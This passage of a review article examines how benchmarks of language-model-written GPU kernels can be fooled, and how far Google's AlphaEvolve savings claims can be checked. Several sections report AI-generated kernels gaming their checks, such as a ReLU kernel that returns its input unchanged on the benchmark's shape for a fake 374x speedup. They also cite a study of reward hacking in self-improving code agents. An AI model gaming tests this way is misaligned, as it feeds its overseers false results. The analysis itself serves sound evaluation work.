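*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, September 2026) plants known faults in kernels, which avoids the question of what language models get wrong. The researchers had a language model write kernels for 188 tasks from levels 1 and 2 and confirmed that they matched PyTorch. They then applied fixed rules that each make one small change, such as replacing a plus with a minus or ending a loop one step early. This technique, known as mutation testing, produced 10,303 altered kernels.

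Some of the altered kernels didn't compile, and others behaved exactly like the original or like one another. Du and colleagues counted a fault as detectable only if they could find a valid input on which the altered kernel failed. That left 7,384 faults. KernelBench's five random inputs missed 1,248 of them, or 16.9%.

| Kind of fault | Example | Detectable faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a minus instead of a plus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
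| Indexing | two axes swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | wrong choice between tied values | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | last few elements left out | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | threads don't wait for one another | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | running totals kept in 16 bits | 271 | 78.6% |

The counts in the table add up to 7,362, which is 22 short of the total. The preprint has other small mismatches, including a leftover note about whether there are 120 or 124 rules, but they are too small to change the overall findings.

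The mix of faults matters more. Nearly half are arithmetic, the kind that the tests catch best, and if all six kinds counted equally, the miss rate would be about 28%. Without the precision faults, which the tolerance partly allows by design, it would be about 15%. Nobody knows which mix best resembles a language model's mistakes. Du and colleagues tried to find out on a small scale by asking a model for 60 optimised kernels. Three were wrong, and the two of those that compiled had kinds of faults already in the table.

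### Why more random tests don't help

Many KernelBench inputs consist of random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a kernel that skips a ReLU step applied to such numbers still gives the right answer. Testing the kernel on more inputs from the same range would not reveal the omission.

The tolerance hides other faults. One task applies a softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. Du and colleagues tested with a tolerance of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

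Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found the same weakness in 4 of the 60 level 1 tasks they examined for *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* Two of their own generated kernels had benefited from this weakness. One, which they considered their best result for two days, applied the softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283, which they noticed because no real kernel could be that fast.

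They now measure the error relative to the size of the correct output, check how much of the output the kernel has written, and use known properties of the operation, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Any one of these checks catches both kernels.

The two studies differ on KernelBench's official tolerance. Du and colleagues use 0.01 throughout, but the code that Agarwal and colleagues quote applies 0.01 only to 16-bit numbers and 0.0001 to 32-bit ones. At the stricter tolerance, all-zero outputs would still pass two of the 60 tasks, but the 16.9% miss rate would probably be lower.

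Harsher inputs can cause the opposite error, which is rejecting a correct kernel. Computers round after each addition, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the difference can exceed the test's tolerance. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method for random testing with very large and very small numbers, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

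Du and colleagues detected 98.0% of the faults with the two best inputs for each task, compared with 83.1% with five random inputs. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, they still detected 94.8%.

KernelBench's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab have also revised the benchmark, as described in *KernelBench v0.1*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had excluded 43 tasks, some because their output was always the same or too small to test. The developers kept the tasks they considered realistic, repaired most of the others and replaced a few. They also enlarged many inputs. The ReLU task, for example, had taken only 0.013 milliseconds, so launch time could hide the kernel's own speed. It now takes about 7 milliseconds. But larger inputs can worsen the tolerance problem, because the average softmax output shrinks as the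 rows get longer.

The revision includes a tool that draws inputs from several distributions, but users have to switch it on. The developers also recommend comparing every result with the hardware's limits. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can do at most 990 trillion per second. A kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds can't have done the full multiplication.

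### A faster version of PyTorch

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed both the tests and the baseline in their July recheck, *KernelBench-Verified*. They asked seven language models for five kernels per task and timed the fastest correct one on an Nvidia H200. They left out three tasks whose correct answer is always zero.

The tests kept the shape of each input and changed its values. A kernel had to pass on the original numbers, on the same numbers multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on the numbers with their signs reversed. GPT-5.5's kernel for the ReLU task failed the sign-reversal test. The kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the benchmark and, if so, returned it unchanged, which gave a speedup of 374x. For any other shape it ran an actual ReLU kernel, so a benchmark that varies only the shapes, as robust-kbench partly does, could have missed this.

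Comparing the claimed speedup with the H200's memory bandwidth would also have exposed this kernel. The input is 1.6 billion numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes. At the H200's top memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second, reading the input and writing the output takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A genuine kernel could therefore be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took about a second or more.

The change of baseline involves TF32, a setting that lets special circuits on recent Nvidia GPUs multiply 32-bit matrices at slightly reduced precision and up to eight times the speed. PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code, but KernelBench's baseline leaves it off. A generated kernel that simply calls Nvidia's matrix library with TF32 enabled therefore looks much faster than PyTorch.

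With both changes, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and the other six models scored between 0.47 and 0.80. On level 1, the new tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90. The fake ReLU kernel alone can explain more than a third of the drop to 1.17, since replacing its speedup of 374 with 1 would lower the average from 1.37 to about 1.29. On level 2, where most tasks contain a matrix product or a convolution, the new baseline lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85.

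Zhang and colleagues also tightened the tolerance to 0.001, so the new inputs are not the only reason their tests are stricter. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the two changes together raised the share of planted faults caught by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues instead that the choice of what to test matters more than the tolerance. It reports that a new verifier and a looser check disagreed 1,487 times in one direction and 14 times in the other. This is weak evidence, because a check that merely had a tighter tolerance would also disagree in one direction. Du and colleagues' 98% detection rate is stronger evidence for the same conclusion, because they reached it with better inputs and the old tolerance.

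### Is the new baseline fair?

Comparing with TF32 makes sense for users who would switch it on anyway, but Zhang and colleagues appear to have switched it on only for PyTorch. They say their method replaces the baseline timing and leaves the evaluation code unchanged, and they concede that it penalises kernels that use Nvidia's library for matrix products. Turning on TF32 would speed up many of those kernels too.

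One example from Zhang and colleagues suggests the same thing. The task is a matrix product followed by four smaller steps, which GPT-5.5's kernel merges. They estimate that PyTorch with TF32 needs 0.8 milliseconds for the product and 0.15 for the rest. The kernel's speedup is 0.21, so it takes about 4.5 milliseconds in total. If its matrix product were as fast as PyTorch's, the merged steps would have to take 3.7 milliseconds instead of 0.15. The small share of time that merging can save, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason, could explain a speedup near 1 but not one of 0.21. A matrix product running without TF32 is a more likely cause.

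Their second experiment largely avoids this problem because it uses BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits automatically. They asked the models for new kernels in this format and again applied all four sets of inputs. GPT-5.5's average speedups were 0.90 on level 1, 1.63 on level 2 and 1.12 on level 3, or about 1.18 overall when weighted by the number of tasks solved. It gained speed in BF16 but was less reliable, solving 84.5% of level 2 tasks compared with 99% in the 32-bit format. Still, the finding that no model beats PyTorch on average applies to 32-bit numbers with this baseline.

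Other baselines would be harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary PyTorch rather than its compiler, which they expect to do better on levels 2 and 3. Kernels written by specialists are the strongest alternative. *K-Search* (2026) compares kernels from several searches with FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels for language models, and reports that the search-generated kernels rarely beat FlashInfer's.

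### Slow kernels in the average

Whether an average comes out above or below 1 also depends on what happens to the slow kernels. For the four speedups of 2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the geometric mean is

$$(2 \times 1.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4)^{1/4} \approx 0.83$$

Nobody has to use the two slow kernels, however. If a programmer keeps PyTorch for those tasks, their speedups become 1, and the mean is

$$(2 \times 1.2 \times 1 \times 1)^{1/4} \approx 1.24$$

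Zhang and colleagues report the first figure, which measures how well the model writes kernels. The second measures how much a careful user gains from them. GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 baseline on 53% of the tasks, so a user who kept only its faster kernels would have an average speedup above 1, even under Zhang and colleagues' strict rules. That user would need to time the chosen kernels again, because picking the faster of two measurements also selects kernels that were faster only by chance. Agarwal and colleagues had to withdraw three speedups after timing them again.

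The geometric mean in KernelBench-Verified also leaves out tasks without a correct kernel, as does the one in *Kernel Foundry* (2026), which describes a different system from the similarly named KernelFoundry. The average can therefore rise when a slow kernel fails its correctness test. If the kernel with a speedup of 0.4 failed, the mean of the other three would be 1.06. This kind of average needs to be reported with the share of correct kernels. On level 1, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 99%.

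### Scores that rise only on the visible tests

KernelBench-Verified gave the models no feedback between their five attempts, so it did not test evolutionary search. Zhang and colleagues expect feedback to improve correctness and speed. They also warn that if a model learns which hidden test it failed, it could adapt to that test without fixing the underlying fault. Nobody seems to have run an evolutionary search under their rules yet.

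The closest large study is *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Zhao, Srikanth and two colleagues at the company Weco AI had three language models improve programs step by step in five set-ups. The models saw their results on one set of tests, and the researchers also measured each program on a held-out set. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations, the visible score rose but the held-out result did not. The figure was 46.8% for ALE-Bench, a collection of algorithm design problems.

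The share of such cases rose with longer searches, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Even the higher figure is below the 73.8% for KernelBench, so it presumably covers a different mix of runs. The increase should still worry anyone who runs a search for thousands of rounds.

Zhao and colleagues call all these cases reward hacking, meaning that the program improved its score without improving at the real task. By that definition, the count can also include legitimate kernels that are overfitted to the visible inputs and lose their advantage on others. A better correctness test would catch a kernel that skips work but not one that is correct but overfitted, so the difference matters to someone repairing the evaluator, even though both are equally disappointing to someone who wants a faster program.

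They also tried asking the model to criticise its own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the score. This lowered the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it did not consistently help on ALE-Bench and sometimes made matters worse. *SpecBench* (2026), the group's later version of the work, includes the workshop study as an appendix.

A simpler experiment can distinguish the two kinds of failure. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a minimal evolutionary search for GPU kernels, in which the language model proposes one kernel per round and the search keeps it only if the score improves. The study compares each kernel's speedup on the configurations used in the search with its speedup on unseen configurations, and separately marks kernels that give wrong results on the unseen ones. An overfitted kernel would lose speed on the unseen configurations,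 while a kernel that skipped necessary work would give wrong results.

Selecting for high scores doesn't always increase exploitation of the evaluator. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a search repeatedly rewrote the software around a language model and kept versions that earned better grades. Later versions exploited the evaluator less often on 38 held-out combinations of a KernelBench kernel and a training context. But the grades didn't depend on kernel tasks, so this doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding about searches that select directly on a kernel's score.

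### How much running time the kernels can affect

Even a genuine speedup of an operation makes little difference to a program that spends little time on it. A 1.235x speedup saves 0.6% of the program's total time when the operation accounts for 3% of it, and about 8% when it accounts for 40%.

Agarwal and colleagues measured both the speedups and the shares of running time. They asked GPT-5.6 to write kernels for the first 60 level 1 tasks, excluding the four that accept an output of all zeros. GPT-5.6 solved 91.1% of the remaining 56. They checked every claimed speedup again in a separate process and compared it with the fastest available version of PyTorch, including the compiled one. Twenty-two speedups passed this check, with a median of 1.235 and a maximum of 3.057. That count may be slightly off, because the paper's figure for speedups before the recheck also works out to 22, even though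 the paper reports that three failed the second timing.

To calculate the shares, they recorded where seven real workloads spend their time. They treated matrix products, convolutions and attention as already optimal, because PyTorch passes these to highly tuned code. They considered most other calculations, such as normalisation and table lookups, to be ones that generated kernels could improve. The remaining time goes mainly to overhead such as copying data.

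| Workload | Already optimal | Within reach | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Image recognition (ResNet-50), in use | 36.8% | 46.1% | not given |
| Image recognition (ResNet-50), training | 29.0% | 55.3% | not given |
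| Recommendation system, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| Recommendation system, in use | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |

Generated kernels can therefore speed up large language models the least, which use the most computing power. If every operation that such kernels could speed up took no time, the running time of the largest model in the table would fall by only 8.9%.

The projected savings are rough estimates, although they are given to two decimal places. Each is 14.8% of the share that could be optimized, a factor derived from a separate test on 12 tasks typical of recommendation systems. Generated kernels beat PyTorch on five of the tasks, or 41.7%, with a median speedup of 1.552. That speedup saves 35.6% of an operation's time, and multiplying this by 41.7% gives 14.8%. Agarwal and colleagues also applied this factor to the language models. With the figures they had taken from KernelBench,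 a 37% success rate and a median speedup of 1.235, the factor would be about 7%, and the projected saving for the largest language model would fall from 1.3% to 0.6%.

For the recommendation system, most of the saving depends on a single kernel, which looks up entries in large tables and takes 37.4% of the running time when the system is in use. Making that kernel 1.552 times as fast would save 13% of the total running time. The kernel may be hard to improve, because compiled PyTorch already performs some table lookups four times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. Agarwal and colleagues calculated these savings from the separate parts and did not time the complete system with new kernels installed.

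AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication kernel for Google by 23%, so Agarwal and colleagues may also be too pessimistic in classifying matrix multiplication as already optimal.

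## Google's reported savings from AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues credited AlphaEvolve with four improvements to Google's own computing systems, including a 23% faster matrix kernel. Google made all the measurements and published the code for only one improvement, a rule for assigning jobs to machines. Outsiders can check whether the figures are consistent with each other, but none seems to have confirmed any of them. Google has since made more claims about its own systems and those of its customers.

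### The scheduling rule

Google's data centres run on Borg, software that assigns each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors (CPUs) are idle, it can't take another job, and those processors are stranded. Assigning jobs resembles the bin packing problem that FunSearch was applied to, except that each item has two sizes, its CPU and memory needs.

AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that scores every machine able to take a job, and Borg prefers machines with high scores. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The published rule is

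$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The two fractions add up to at least 2, and they reach 2 only when $c = m$. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use up CPU and memory at the same rate. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of both. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Free on the machine | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
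| 4 CPUs, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 CPUs, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The third machine ranks highest. The first ranks lowest because the job would leave it with 72 gigabytes of memory but only 2 CPUs, and much of that memory could go unused for lack of CPUs.

The search tested candidate scheduling rules in a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of Google's workloads, with the rule then in production as the baseline. Novikov and colleagues tested the best candidate on recent workloads that the search hadn't seen, then deployed it across the fleet. They report that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulation, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. The rule can't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because Borg excludes those machines first.

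This is the best supported of the four claims, since it has a held-out test and a measurement in real use. The size of the gain is less certain. Novikov and colleagues don't publish the old rule, give a margin of error or explain how they measured the effect after deployment. Google's workload keeps changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison could be wrong by as much as the effect. Running both rules at the same time on similar clusters would be more convincing, and Google may have done so.

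### The matrix kernel

The kernel splits large matrix products into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile sizes. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The baseline was a rule designed by Google's experts. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's actual users and held out half of them for testing. Tiling changes only how the kernel divides the work, so the product stays the same apart from rounding.

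Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the average speedup of 23% includes the shapes used in the search, or whether common shapes are weighted more heavily than rare ones. Google uses the new rule in production but hasn't published it. Novikov and colleagues also give different figures for the engineering time saved. In the paper, they contrast days of automated experiments with "several months" of engineering, but in the announcement they say the earlier effort took weeks.

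The 23% can be tested against the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. If 23% faster means a speedup of 1.23, and $f$ is the kernel's share of the old training time, then

$$(1-f)+\frac{f}{1.23}=0.99, \qquad f=\frac{0.01}{1-1/1.23}\approx 0.053$$

If making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cut training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time. If the 23% instead means 23% less running time, the share is 4.3%. The 1% is rounded, so with a speedup of 1.23 the share could be anywhere from 2.7% to 8%. All of these shares are believable for a single kernel, and far below the share that Agarwal and colleagues found for matrix products and similar operations in training a language model.

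The figures are therefore consistent, but this doesn't show that they are true. A 10% speedup and a 0.5% saving would be just as consistent. Novikov and colleagues also may not have measured the 1% separately. They call it a "corresponding" reduction, and if they calculated it from the kernel's speedup and its share of training time, the figures had to agree.

The 1% and the 0.7% can't be added together, because the scheduling rule recovers CPU and memory, while the kernel saves time on TPUs.

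### The attention kernel and the chip circuit

The third result concerns attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited code that Google's compiler had generated for one configuration of a model used on GPUs. The evaluator timed each version and compared its output on random inputs with that of the original code. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which matters because random tests can miss faults, as the KernelBench studies showed.

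Novikov and colleagues report that the attention kernel became 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. The search was meant to reduce the running time of the whole module, but they give no figure for that speedup, which must lie between 15% and 32%. They also don't name the GPU or publish either version of the code. Unlike with the first two results, they don't specifically report deploying this one, so it is a speedup rather than a demonstrated saving. The announcement describes the kernel result as "up to a 32.5% speedup", which makes a result for one configuration sound like the best of several.

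The fourth result is a simpler arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Engineers describe circuits in a language called Verilog, which synthesis tools translate into logic gates. AlphaEvolve searched for ways to reduce the area and power of a circuit that engineers had already optimised, and found some unnecessary bits to remove. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. The benefit was finding the simplification earlier in the design process. The announcement omits the fact that the synthesis tools also found it. Neither account includes figures for the area or power saved, and Google hasn't published the circuit.

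### The first-year account

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reviewed AlphaEvolve's first year. They quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, describing a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the next generation of TPUs. It's unclear whether he means the circuit from 2025. If he does, it's hard to see why he calls it counterintuitive, since standard tools also found that change.

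Spanner, Google's distributed database, writes more data to storage than its users submit because it regularly merges and rewrites its files. Google reports that AlphaEvolve cut the ratio of data written to data submitted by 20%, which would take a database from ten gigabytes written per gigabyte submitted to eight. Google also says AlphaEvolve "provided insights" for compiler changes that made software take up nearly 9% less storage, but doesn't specify how much of that reduction came from the search. For rules that decide which data to keep in fast memory, it reports only that development took two days instead of months.

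The research results include a 5% increase in the accuracy of natural-disaster predictions. They also include quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones, and a neural network for planning the flow of electricity that found workable solutions 88% of the time instead of 14%. The review presents this last result as one for electricity grids, whereas Pushmeet Kohli, Google Cloud's chief scientist, says AlphaEvolve's potential for stabilising grids was shown in simulations.

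The review doesn't describe the evaluator, test data or checks behind any of these figures, so they are harder to assess than the 2025 claims, for which readers at least know what Google compared.

### Claims by customers

When Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale in July 2026, it published statements from more than a dozen outside users. The most informative evidence comes from JetBrains, which makes programming tools and ran its own tests. JetBrains' *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up indexing, the background work that lets programmers search and navigate a project. AlphaEvolve rewrote the data structure that stores the index. Unit tests checked correctness, and the fitness score was based on how long it took to read and write artificial data.

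Most searches of more than 50 rounds improved this score by 15–20%. JetBrains then tried five candidates in the full program on a sample project, and two produced a statistically significant gain. The best reduced the indexing time by about 4.6%, from 17.4 ± 0.5 seconds to 16.6 ± 0.2 seconds. Another candidate had also done well on the artificial data but was no faster in the full program, at 17.5 seconds. JetBrains had not yet tested whether its users would notice a difference.

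The larger figure spread more widely. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) credits JetBrains with improving its programs' performance "by over 15-20%". InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports the same figure as an improvement in code completion, but JetBrains didn't measure code completion.

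FM Logistic, which runs warehouses, has also described its test in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026), which reports routes 10.4% more efficient than those of the company's previous best program. The evaluator measured the average distance travelled per item collected on 60 tours, a little over an hour's work. It penalised programs that assigned a box twice, overloaded a truck or took too long to compute. It also penalised missed orders, a check the transaction-scheduling benchmark lacked.

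The program now runs in a Polish warehouse. Klimowicz, an engineer at FM Logistic, and Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, expect it to save more than 15,000 kilometres a year at full scale. That would be 10.4% of about 144,000 kilometres a year. Several dozen drivers would together cover roughly 400 kilometres a day, which is plausible. But Klimowicz and Nawalgaria don't mention testing the program on held-out tours. A search that tries thousands of programs on the same 60 tours could easily overfit them, so the distance driven since deployment would be better evidence than the 10.4%.

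The table sorts these and other claims by how much outsiders can learn about the test.

| User | Reported gain | Source of the figure | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | 4.6% less indexing time | JetBrains | test method and error margins |
| qBraid | better codes for quantum chemistry | qBraid and Google | linked research paper |
| FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient routes | FM Logistic and Google | description of evaluator and program |
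| Klarna | training speed doubled | Klarna | statement and linked post |
| Kinaxis | over 22% better forecasts, over 90% less running time | Kinaxis | statement and linked post |
| Coolblue | over 5% lower forecast error | Coolblue | statement |
| PacBio | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | Google | statement without the figure, linked post |
| Schrödinger | about 4 times faster molecular models | Google | statement without the figure, linked post |

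qBraid's claim may be the easiest to recheck, because researchers can test a code without access to the company's systems. For the others, an outsider would need private data or programs. Some of the headline figures also need a definition. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius say that BASF, a chemical company, improved its planning and forecasting models "by over 80%", without saying what the 80% measures. They also write that Schrödinger quadrupled the speed of "molecular discovery", although the fourfold speedup in the first-year account applies only to training and running one kind of model. For WPP, an advertising group, the first-year account gives an accuracy gain of 10%, while the company's own statement gives 5–10%, depending on the use.

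InfoQ points out that all the customer figures come from Google or its customers and that there are no independent benchmarks. No replication seems to have appeared since. The commercial service lets outsiders run AlphaEvolve on their own problems, with an evaluator on their own computers. They can test whether the system works for them, but they can't use it to confirm a saving in Google's data centres.

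### How much deployment proves

Deployment at Google's scale is a demanding test. Real workloads include cases that a simulator leaves out, and Google pays for its own machines, so it has reason to measure honestly and to remove a rule that wastes capacity. By May 2025 the scheduling rule had been in production for more than a year. Google also compared its results with programs it was already using, which is the right baseline for a saving. Replacing a production program saves resources even if that program was poor, whereas the weak baselines in KernelBench raise doubts about how good the new kernels are.

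Davis, who was sceptical of the mathematical results, found the production gains impressive. He said he couldn't evaluate them in depth because Google had given too little information and he lacked the expertise.

A rule's continued use in production is much better evidence that it works than that it saves 0.7%, because Google would presumably keep a rule that saved 0.2%. Google's public claims may also be less careful than its internal measurements. Its announcement omitted the synthesis tools, for example, and it now has a further incentive to present AlphaEvolve favourably because it sells the system.

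Google could make its claims easier to check without revealing much. The scheduling formula is already public, as are usage records from Google's clusters (cited in Kanas and Rzadca's 2023 paper, *A Poisson-Based Approximation Algorithm for Stochastic Bin Packing of Bernoulli Items*). Anyone could use those records to compare the formula with standard packing rules. To test the 0.7% figure, outsiders would also need the old rule, which Google replaced before May 2024, and a sample of more recent workloads. Other companies have released similar data. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025) covers the placement of virtual machines in SAP's cloud and cites cluster records that Alibaba published in 2018.

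The matrix kernel is more sensitive, because the shapes of its inputs could reveal the dimensions of Gemini's layers. Google could keep those shapes private and release the old and new tiling rules, which outsiders could time on an openly available model using rented TPUs. The speedup would differ from the reported 23%, but the test would show whether the new rule is generally faster. To let outsiders check the reported 1% cut in Gemini's training time, Google would also need to give the kernel's share of that time and say whether it measured the saving or calculated it.

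Someone could recheck the attention kernel speedup with the name of the GPU and the code from before and after the search. Checking the chip claim requires only the percentage changes in area and power that remain after the synthesis tools have simplified both versions of the circuit. If both changes are zero, AlphaEvolve saved some design time but made no difference to the chip.

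## Whether the evolutionary search earned the result: comparisons with simpler sampling

Checking a result can show that a packing is valid or a program is correct, but not whether evolutionary search was needed to find it. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving the same language model the same task without evolution. Repeated sampling often came close to evolutionary search and sometimes beat it, but evolutionary search did clearly better on a few tasks.

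These comparisons used open systems, not AlphaEvolve. Google offered AlphaEvolve in a private preview from December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and opened it to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, 2026). Most researchers couldn't run it before then, and open code still suits experiments better than a rented service because researchers can change one part at a time. Most have therefore used OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI that aims to find solutions after trying few programs. Results for these systems apply to AlphaEvolve only to the extent that it works the same way.

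### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler baselines on nine problems where AlphaEvolve had set records. They spent $20 on language models for each method on each problem.

The first method is independent sampling, in which the researchers give the model the same prompt repeatedly and keep the best program. The second, conditioned sampling, starts by generating 20 programs in the same way. For each later batch of 20, the prompt also includes three programs from the previous batch, with their results. The method picks those three at random from the programs that ran without an error, so it doesn't favour high scorers, although the results show the model which of the three did best. After ten batches, it starts again without any earlier programs in the prompt.

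All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. The table also gives AlphaEvolve's published results.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of an autoconvolution (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Flatness of an autoconvolution (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
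| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| 16 points, squared distance ratio (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| 11 points in a triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
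| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Conditioned sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, but those results are close to ties. Gideoni and colleagues treat results as equal if they differ by less than about one part in 100,000, and by that rule the only visible lead over AlphaEvolve is 0.00004, on the circles problem.

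On the kissing number problem, by contrast, both baselines reached only 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593 and the 592 that mathematicians already had. But ShinkaEvolve, which does use evolution, reached only 402, so the gap between the baselines and AlphaEvolve is weak evidence that evolution itself helps. AlphaEvolve also had more expert knowledge in its set-up and an unknown, probably much larger, budget, while the $20 experiments stopped every program after five minutes.

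The comparison with ShinkaEvolve has a weakness too, because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. A luckier run might have reversed some of the results. For the baselines they did estimate the role of luck. Suppose independent sampling has produced $n$ programs, of which $c$ are at least as good as ShinkaEvolve's best. If the budget pays for $k$ programs, the chance of getting at least one good one is

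$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of 2,000 programs are good and the budget covers only 1,000, the chance of getting at least one good program is about 75%. This calculation accounts for luck in the sampling, but it treats ShinkaEvolve's single result as fixed.

Using the same prompt for every method mattered. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circles states the best known result and offers hints, such as placing larger circles in the middle. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with the plain prompt. The same hints lowered the two baselines' results to 2.626 and 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that their own system tends to make. A study that compares two systems, each with its own prompt, may therefore be measuring differences between the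 prompts rather than the systems.

The baselines also did well outside mathematics. With 50 programs per method, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten algorithm-design problems from ALE-Bench. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a search designed for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. Programs for these competitions rarely ran at the first attempt, so both baselines needed an extra step for the model to fix its errors.

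Gideoni and colleagues expect the same pattern at larger budgets. They cite a later study of formal proofs by George Tsoukalas and others, in which a very simple search competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. That study gives the claim some support, but the kissing number is a reason not to extend it to every problem. Gideoni and colleagues are unlikely to have set up ShinkaEvolve badly, because two of the three had ties to Sakana AI and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with its runs.

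### A human change that gained more than any search

Before a search begins, somebody has to decide what it may vary. Gideoni and colleagues tested the effect of that decision on the uncertainty inequality. For a function $f$, let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. The aim is to make the product of $A(f)$ and the same quantity for the Fourier transform of $f$ as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's set-up followed earlier mathematicians and allowed only functions of the form

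$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n\,H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right)e^{-\pi x^2}$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are fixed polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, and the search chooses the weights $\alpha_n$ so that $f(0)=0$. Each of these functions is its own Fourier transform, so the product is simply $A(f)^2$. Within this family AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all arrived at 0.3521, slightly below the earlier 0.3523.

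Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight weights instead of four and rescaled the polynomials, because the original scaling causes numerical errors at higher orders. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement of 0.0039, which is roughly twenty times what the searches had gained in the old family. Mathematicians had already gone lower with other polynomials, so this isn't a record. A search still had to find the eight weights, but any of the three methods could do it, so most of the credit for the gain belongs to the people who changed the formula.

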